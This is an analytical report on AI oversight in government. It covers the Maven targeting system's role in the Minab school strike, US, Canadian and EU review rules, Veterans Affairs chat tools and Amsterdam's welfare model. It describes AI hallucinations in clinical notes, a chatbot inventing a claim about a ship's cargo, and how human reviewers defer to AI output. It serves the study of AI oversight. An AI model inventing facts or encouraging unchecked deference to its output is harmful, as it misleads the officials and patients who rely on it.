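The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines information from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and to rank them by importance. It can match each target with a nearby unit and a weapon. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A Pentagon official said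 in September that over 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

In late 2024 Maven gained access to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Klare reports that by May 2026 Anthropic could no longer provide services to the US military because it had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that other companies, including OpenAI, were to take over its role. Accounts of Claude's part in the war differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

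Pentagon officials say that commanders make every decision to strike, and nobody has reported that software launched the missiles at Minab. The strike on the school is therefore a case in which people made the final decision but lacked, or did not use, the information they needed to make it well.

### How a school stayed in the records as a base

Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that the school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, according to Bloomberg, satellite images also showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

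In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people planning the strike. The Decoder reports that officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

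The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the building already looked like a school. Better use of these old pictures might have prevented the error, which suggests that their age was not the only problem. Either nobody looked at them closely, or someone did and trusted the label instead.

The missiles also hit a public health clinic. NPR found that it had been walled off from the base around 2024 and had opened in 2025. An analyst working in 2019 could not have recorded this, so connecting the databases, which might have saved the school, would not have saved the clinic. That would have required recent imagery or the local news reports of its opening.

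### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July that the military's target-development platform contained warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that senior commanders bypassed them. CNN's sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen writes that two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

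If this is right, an automatic check had correctly identified the weakness in the evidence, which was that nobody had recently confirmed how the building was used. The check could detect this without data showing that the building was a school. But it could not block the target, and the people who could override it were also under pressure to produce a long list of targets.

Bloomberg's sources said that staff then entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. They said work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said this pace left less time for further confirmation.

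The first missile to hit the school may not have caused all the deaths. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and then a second missile hit that room. Just Security reports three missiles, while Bloomberg reports two. It is not public whether anyone could have reassessed the target between impacts or whether planners had fixed the whole sequence in advance.

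### Was AI to blame?

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called a human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further and argues that an AI system might have prevented it, because people missed changes in the imagery and public information that software could have searched. This view has some historical support. In 1999, long before anyone used Maven, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

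Bloomberg's sources listed three failures: overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

What Palantir says about its software and what the officials say about the staff could both be true. People who wrongly believe that a system has a safety feature may skip a check they would otherwise have made. That would be automation bias, even if the system worked exactly as its makers intended. CNN's account of the warnings makes it harder to know how much this mattered, because nobody has said publicly whether Maven displayed them. They may have appeared in another system while staff using Maven assumed that any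 doubtful entry had already been removed.

Just Security suggests that if Maven used old classifications without checking them, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. A target on a ranked list with a weapon already assigned probably looks better researched than a line in a 1980s database, even though the evidence for both may be the same.

It seems very unlikely that AI created the error. The wrong label existed years before the war, and officials had plenty of time to correct it but didn't. In another American case that Torpey mentions, by contrast, a chatbot invented the claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. But the label in the Minab case did no harm while it was only a database record, and Maven helped turn a very large number of records into strikes very quickly.

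Hitting targets faster leads to more mistakes per day, even if each target receives as much scrutiny as before. If one in every 1,000 approved targets is actually a civilian building, a force that hits 50 targets a day will make such a mistake about once every 20 days, while a force that hits 1,000 a day will make about one every day. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which at the same error rate would mean about 13 civilian buildings. The real error rate is unknown, but keeping the number of mistakes from rising at that pace would require much better checks. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. That goal gives them little reason to slow down for a doubtful target.

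In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Just Security, writing when only a preliminary inquiry existed, thought that a mistake based on old records would break the law of war. It thought such a mistake would probably not be a war crime under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, because nobody seemed to have known that the building was a school. CNN's later report of a warning that information was old weakens the case that the strike was a simple mistake, but such a warning would not by itself have shown that the building was a school.

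### Has AI made strikes safer?

Supporters of AI targeting say that it makes strikes more accurate and so reduces harm to civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined this claim by studying American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm rose afterwards and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

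The number of strikes that Maven supported is still classified, so Airwars could compare the campaign before and after Maven arrived but could not separate strikes that used it from strikes that did not. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes rose, so more civilians might have died even without Maven. The early algorithms mostly recognised objects in drone footage, whereas the version used in Iran helped to assemble and rank lists of targets. The study is a good reason to doubt claims that AI has already made strikes safer, but it cannot show that AI made them more dangerous, and it is only indirect evidence about Minab.

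One of Shabibi's examples, from Syria in 2019, shows more clearly what a checker would need to examine. During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but not identified who was inside, so a reviewer who only confirmed the detection would have approved the strike.

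### What a public map would have added

The school was easy to find. It had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of activity online. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined about 40 publicly available satellite images covering 25 years when it investigated the strike.

Such sources would have been valuable because they did not depend on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had supplied the old classification. Five officers who read the same database entry have only one piece of evidence. A map that shows a school in the same place is a second piece, and the conflict between the two is a reason to check recent imagery.

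Public maps contain mistakes and omit many civilian buildings, and an enemy could label a weapons store as a school. A civilian label should therefore prompt analysts to stop and check a target rather than remove it automatically, and they should not treat a missing label as confirmation that the target is military. Typing the coordinates of planned targets into a public website might also reveal the plan, though analysts could use a downloaded copy of the map.

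Checking the targets would have taken little staff time. At 15 minutes per target, comparing 1,000 targets with a map, a web search and a recent satellite image would take 250 hours, or just over three working days for ten people. Doubtful sites would take longer, but they would probably be a small share of the list.

This work could have been done before the war. A moving target may leave only minutes for a decision, but a naval base doesn't move. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Centcom would have had a longstanding list of targets for a conflict with Iran, and that the lesson was to review such lists more closely and more often. The pace of the war's first day left staff little time, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the record in the previous seven years.

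### Cuts to the people who check

Until early 2025 the Pentagon was building up a group of specialists for this work. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on its civilian-harm programme, including roughly 30 at a new coordinating centre near the Pentagon. Before a campaign, they would have mapped where civilians lived and worked, and checked and updated the no-strike list.

After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025, the programme lost about 90% of its staff. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica's sources said Centcom later filled "a handful" of the empty posts to help with the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources put the number across the whole department at under 20, and said none of them had reviewed the Minab site before the strike. At 15 minutes a target, the remaining specialist would have needed over six weeks to look up 1,000 sites.

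The programme's critics defend the cuts by arguing that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that further oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. Hegseth wants the military to concentrate on "lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Centcom's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators last year that he would make the programme's ideas "part of our culture".

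The Minab strike is a difficult case for this argument because the normal procedures were in force and did not stop it. The claim that a full team would have prevented it comes mostly from people who worked in the programme. The teams were only a few years old, and it is not known whether the school was on the no-strike list. The former staff's claim is more plausible because the missing task was routine. Updating a list of schools was part of their job, whereas officers under orders to find 1,000 targets had many other things to do.

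The Pentagon also cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of weapons and other systems under realistic conditions. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that it did redundant work the law did not require, and that this slowed the delivery of equipment to troops.

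This office tests systems and does not review individual targets, so a larger staff would not have looked up the school. But it could have helped by testing Maven realistically, giving users some outdated records and watching what they did with them. If users assumed that the software would flag outdated records, the testers could report the problem before a war. A separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had also filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, the month of the strike, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

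### The investigation

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the US military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. A third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. His sources called this delay unprecedented for such a notable strike.

A US official told CNN that the Pentagon wanted an investigator from outside Centcom, with no link to agencies that might have contributed to the mistake. This explanation is reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency usually does the third stage and had supplied the faulty classification, so its analysts would have been examining their own agency's work. CNN's sources replied that the military could have done both the third stage and an outside investigation.

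The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general outside Centcom, who submitted a report in April. Centcom then kept it. The official said the failures went back years and needed more examination. But Centcom had also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, even though American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from the interviews. An independent investigator can still have little effect if the headquarters under investigation controls who reads the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes one of several attempts by members of Congress to see the findings. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the full report had been almost complete for months.

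Cohen's sources suspect another motive. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the country's capabilities. Hegseth later fired the agency's director. The sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat. The Pentagon has not confirmed this, but analysts elsewhere in the military may well have noticed the firing.

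### AI as the new checker

Centcom changed its procedures before the report was published. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Centcom has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

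These changes address what went wrong at Minab, and software is well suited to part of the job. It can compare thousands of records with maps and business listings, and repeat the comparison the night before a strike. Public information also gives the check a source outside the military's own databases, which it previously lacked.

In other respects the check is not independent. The same company supplies the system that helps rank targets and the features that check them, and the same headquarters runs both. The National Academies' warning about testers who share a tool with the developers applies here. If Maven misreads a satellite image when assembling a target, it may misread the image again when checking the target, and a second AI model may have the same weakness.

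Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases. If an analyst uses Maven to discover that a base has become a school, somebody still has to change the record. Otherwise the wrong label will remain for the next user, or for a colleague working in another system, as it did after 2019.

The new features could increase reliance on the system. Before the strike, some staff expected Maven to flag old records when it had no such function. Now that it has one, they have more reason to treat the lack of a flag as proof that a target is sound. That would be safe only if the system misses very few errors, and neither Centcom nor Palantir has published how many it misses. "Some anomalies" could mean most of the errors in the database or a small fraction of them.

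A flag will also achieve little if commanders can ignore it as easily as they reportedly ignored the earlier warnings. Centcom could require someone outside the targeting team to clear each flag in writing before anyone may approve the strike. This need not take long for a fixed site. It would also record who accepted the risk, which investigators have had to reconstruct, among other things, through interviews.

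Centcom could measure how many errors the new features miss by planting false records in a test version of the database, such as clinics labeled as military sites, and counting how many of them Maven fails to flag. Testers from outside Centcom and Palantir should choose the false records. The Minab school would make a poor test because the designers built the features with it in mind.

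## Checks required by rule: Canada, the United States and the European Union

Senior American commanders were reportedly able to bypass the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A binding rule can make a check harder to skip, and Canada, the United States and the European Union each have rules for AI. They differ in how they identify the systems that need checking. Canadian departments answer a scored questionnaire, American agencies judge how far a decision rests on the AI's output, and European law lists risky uses. None of these methods would reliably identify a policy paper that an official wrote with a chatbot.

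### Canada's scores and peer reviews

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that "makes or supports" an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes tools that only advise. A Canadian version of the Home Office's tool for summarising interviews would probably be covered, even though a caseworker decides each claim.

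Before using such a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about the system's design, its data and the kind of decision involved. The weighted answers produce a score, which places the project at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Projects at level 2 or above need peer review by experts, under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Higher levels also require stricter safeguards. Adopting these does not lower the level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so a department cannot argue that its safeguards make peer review unnecessary.

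The department itself fills in the questionnaire and selects the reviewers, who can come from other public bodies, universities, non-governmental organisations or specialist firms. A university researcher with nothing to gain from the project is likely to be more independent than a firm hoping for more work, though Deloitte did tell its Australian client that it could not give the assurance the client wanted.

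The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of a system's algorithmic impact assessment before the system goes into production, and to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. Departments must also publish the peer review or a plain-language summary of it. Early publication lets outsiders object before the system affects anyone, although a department that publishes only a summary could play down the criticism. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists both peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

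Peer review is good at finding faults that affect many cases, such as worse treatment of one group than another. But it happens before the system goes into use, so it cannot find a wrong sentence in the summary of one applicant's file.

### The American memorandum

The main American rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI, but also to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to government services.

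The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including work on asylum, benefits, federal hiring and medical diagnosis. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. National security systems are exempt, so the rule would probably not have applied to Maven. The memorandum also gives the public no rights it could enforce against an agency.

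An agency must test high-impact AI before using it. If the supplier will not share the code or data, staff can query the system and examine its answers. The agency also writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews this assessment and notes any concerns. An official then reads the comments and signs to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and offer the people it affects a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

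The independent reviewer in this process has limited independence because they work for the agency, review their colleagues' assessment, and cannot stop the system. Vought encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a programme's results accept its risks, so the person who most wants the system may overrule the reviewer. An argument for this is that the official understands the work and will have to answer for a failure. The official's signature also records who accepted the risk.

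A chief AI officer can waive any safeguard for a particular system if applying that safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. These conditions are fairly strict, but the same officer is supposed to promote AI in the agency. Small pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them.

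According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even for uses that the directive prohibits.

### What agencies disclosed

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updated inventory. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known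 the deadline for a year. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had still not met even the administration's minimal standards.

Other agencies reclassified systems. The Department of Energy moved two Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since Copilot does plenty of routine work, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

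Forty-one US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies were still updating their entries at the time, so the share may since have fallen.

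Agencies reported a completed independent review for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and one in progress for 90, and gave no answer for 318, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside count from OMB's published file. Many of the 318 may have been pilots or still in development, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for uses that are fully deployed. Among the 127 uses with an answer, 29% had a completed review, by the agencies' own account.

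Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had not classed the tool as high-impact, so it did not need the waiver. Agencies have less reason to seek waivers when they can decide that a use is not high-impact.

Agencies often decide that a use in a presumed category is not high-impact. The 445 uses exclude another 110 that agencies judged this way, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had removed the higher-risk label from 32 and added it to eight. The 32 include software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies reasoned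 that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

The earlier rules, under President Biden, covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on those policies, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. The Canadian word "supports" is close to the easier test, but it covers many more systems, some of which matter very little.

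### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. It accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and after the April deadline it had filled in every risk field for the 90 it had deployed. Its high-impact uses did not include two chat tools that its clinicians could use with patients' information, although an outsider comparing inventories would have thought the department unusually diligent.

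The department's inspector general (VA OIG), an internal watchdog with its own investigators, examined two chat tools in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The department built one, VA GPT, and the other was Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The department had not classified either as high-impact, so it had not applied the safeguards. It had applied them to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, but staff were using the chat tools for similar work. Inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

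The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors thought the comparison was flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text, which a clinician can copy into a patient's record. The leaders had a stronger argument when they cited M-25-21. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of a memorandum about removing barriers, but the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

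VA OIG drew on a study of AI-written clinical notes to show what could go wrong. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the 1.5% is a share of sentences and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one major hallucination in a note of 40 sentences is

1 − (1 − 0.015 × 0.44)⁴⁰ ≈ 23%.

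The study did not test the department's own tools, and newer models may do better. A clinician who has just seen the patient should also notice some of the errors.

Nobody knows how many AI errors clinicians notice. The department's patient-safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and inspectors who searched it for mentions of AI found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI errors and the department could not tell which records AI had helped to write. A clinician who corrected an invented symptom might not think of it as a safety incident.

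The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They wrote that they had checked its output against the original material, and that their use was not high-impact because AI was not a principal basis for their decisions. They may well be right, but other agencies give the same reason for exempting their own systems, and outsiders have little way to tell which users are careful.

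In its reply, the department agreed to evaluate whether the chat tools need safeguards like those for Ambient AI Scribe, and to train staff to report AI-related errors. It agreed "in principle" to define which clinical uses are allowed. It promised guidance by April 2027 on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse, but did not promise to reclassify the tools. A working group led by the two offices that support the tools' use will write the guidance.

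The April 2027 target is 15 months after VA OIG first warned that the health service had no formal process for tracking safety problems with generative AI. In the meantime, the department added patient-safety specialists to a committee that assesses AI and began planning an AI category for its reporting system.

### When human review removes the duty to test

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that most AI used in hiring is not high-impact. OPM reasons that the AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data", evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI-assisted work. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. OPM acknowledges this but argues that the exemption does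 not come from oversight alone, because the official's own review provides the justification for the decision.

OPM's interpretation makes sense if the official reads every application and forms a view of each candidate. But agencies will often want AI so that officials can read less. Suppose a system ranks 200 applicants and an official carefully reviews the top ten. The official may have good reasons for choosing among those ten, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 190. Only testing across many applicants would show whether it rejects good candidates or treats some groups unfairly, and OPM's interpretation removes the requirement for that testing.

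Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but criticised this part of the memo. He pointed out that AI could assess, summarise and recommend candidates without having to meet the minimum safeguards.

The exemption's value depends on the quality of the human review, and experiments have found that people overseeing AI often defer to it. Agencies may also lack the staff to review well. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

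### Europe's human overseers

The EU AI Act (2024) covers companies as well as public bodies. It lists high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, the examination of asylum claims and some police work. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

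Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Few laws mention the problem so directly, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it, and the overseer is usually someone who works with the system every day. The article mostly requires a human in the loop and does not require that person to have a separate source of information.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a work computer.

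A much larger exception allows EU or national lawmakers to remove the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are probably the main public bodies that would want to identify strangers this way, so the exception could cover most of the important cases.

Where the rule does apply, requiring two people to check a match "separately" should help, because the second person cannot simply agree with the first. But if both look at the same two photographs, they may make correlated errors, with both mistaking one person for another who looks similar. A second reviewer who checked an identity document or the person's known whereabouts would be more likely to catch the mistake. M-25-21 has no two-person rule, even for Mobile Fortify, the Homeland Security app that agents use to photograph people and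 search a database for a match.

Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because technical standards were not ready. Anyone relying on the two-person rule would therefore need to check which date is in force.

### Plans that trigger none of the rules

All three regimes work best for systems that help make the same kind of decision about many people. They would treat some of the AI-assisted work in earlier cases very differently.

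| AI-assisted work | Canada's directive | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of asylum interviews | Probably covered, as support for decisions about individuals | Presumed high-impact, unless the agency finds that the summary is not a principal basis | On the high-risk list, unless the tool only does preparatory work that poses little risk |
| A ranked list of military targets | Probably not covered | Not covered if the software is part of a national security system | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |
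| A plan to close schools, drafted with a chatbot | Probably not covered, as general policy | Unlikely to count as high-impact | Not on the high-risk list |

Tromsø's school plan could have affected thousands of families, far more people than a single asylum decision affects. But officials would probably have described ChatGPT as a writing aid, and the decision belonged to the council. The same would be true of South Africa's AI policy, whose false references got through several rounds of approval.

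In the United States, OMB lets agencies report common uses of AI collectively, including writing first drafts of documents and briefings and summarising long reports. Agencies must still report high-impact uses separately, but someone first has to recognise that a draft could be one. Collective reporting is sensible for most drafts, because a register of every email edited with AI would be too long to be useful. But it also means that a funding notice written with AI can be grouped with harmless documents and go unnoticed.

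There will be many of those documents. OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, told a conference that more than three-quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, FedScoop reported.

Someone who later wants to know what a chatbot contributed may find little evidence. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Material can become a record if officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it, but some of these records are "intermediary" and officials may destroy them once the next version exists. This follows the usual treatment of drafts and saves storage. In Tromsø, however, the chat logs revealed that the AI had done much more than supply references.

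The EU AI Act comes closest to covering such plans in its separate labelling duty. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A municipality could easily claim this exemption for a consultation paper that a manager had read, even if nobody had looked up the sources. OPM's interpretation likewise lets an official avoid a safeguard by pointing to a review whose quality nobody has tested.

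### Central review or stronger auditors?

A central reviewer could at least stop agencies from making the final decision on their own systems. *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated Government of Canada draft, would have sent projects at levels 2 and 3 to a government-wide technology board and required specific authority from the Treasury Board at level 4. Such a board would see many similar projects and not work for the department that wanted the system. But it would know less about the department's work, and every project would have to wait for a decision.

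Delay is a serious objection. According to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, and agencies were being "overly cautious" about AI that might help. Older safeguards have also become very slow. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) cites a national air-quality standard for which changing one number took three years and officials had to process 700,000 public comments.

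The number of central reviewers needed depends on which uses they check. Spending ten working days on each of the 445 high-impact uses would take 4,450 days, or about 20 people for a year. Spending ten days on each of the 3,600 reported uses would take more than 160 people. The US government is large enough to afford 20 reviewers, but qualified people are scarce. Brookings found only 160 federal job advertisements for full-time AI experts since the start of 2025.

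Checking only the classifications would take much less work. In about six months, one reviewer spending a day on each could check the 110 uses that agencies had ruled not to be high-impact. A mistake does the most damage at this stage because a wrong classification removes all the later safeguards at once. Chief AI officers already have to give OMB these determinations on request, so this check would not need a new law or delay systems that agencies had classified correctly. It would have missed the Veterans Affairs chat tools unless the department had listed them among the 110.

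Audit units can find cases like that because they choose their own subjects, as the Dutch audit office does when it examines government algorithms. VA OIG looked at tools that the department had decided did not need special attention. Searching a shared collection of prompts was enough to show that staff were using the tools for clinical work. VA OIG published its first warning three months after starting, despite losing more than three weeks to a government shutdown. But the tools were already in use, and an auditor can only recommend changes.

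Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to welcome auditors. Each agency would keep a file on every AI system it used in an official action, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A major change to the model could require a new public process. Because an agency can use one audit to support many decisions, the cost of auditing should grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

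The file could cover a chatbot that helped write a regulation, which is more than M-25-21 usually requires. But a model can pass a good audit and still invent a reference in a particular document. A judge who deferred to the audit might then trust a badly sourced regulation too much.

A simpler rule for plans and policy papers would require someone outside the drafting team to look up the sources of any plan above a certain cost, whether or not the drafters had used AI. Officials would not have to argue about whether a chatbot was a principal basis for the plan, or admit to having used one. At five minutes per reference, checking a plan with 100 references would take a little over eight hours, and much of the time spent on checks would go on plans with nothing wrong with them.

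## A trial that was stopped: Amsterdam's welfare model and the Dutch auditors

Canada's rule requires peer review before a system goes into use, when a department can still abandon it fairly cheaply. Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, in 2019. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applicants, found it biased and no better than its own staff, and abandoned it.

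Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check because the city let journalists test it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) presents their main story, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) explains the analysis. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and city officials ran them and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the totals largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports.

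### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall, and in some cases visit their home unannounced. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

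The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first decision. The model estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning likely to contain a significant error, which need not be fraud. It did not decide who received money. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model might keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

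Officials knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including whether applicants had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. The model, an "explainable boosting machine", adds up separate contributions from the characteristics, so staff can see what raised a score. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

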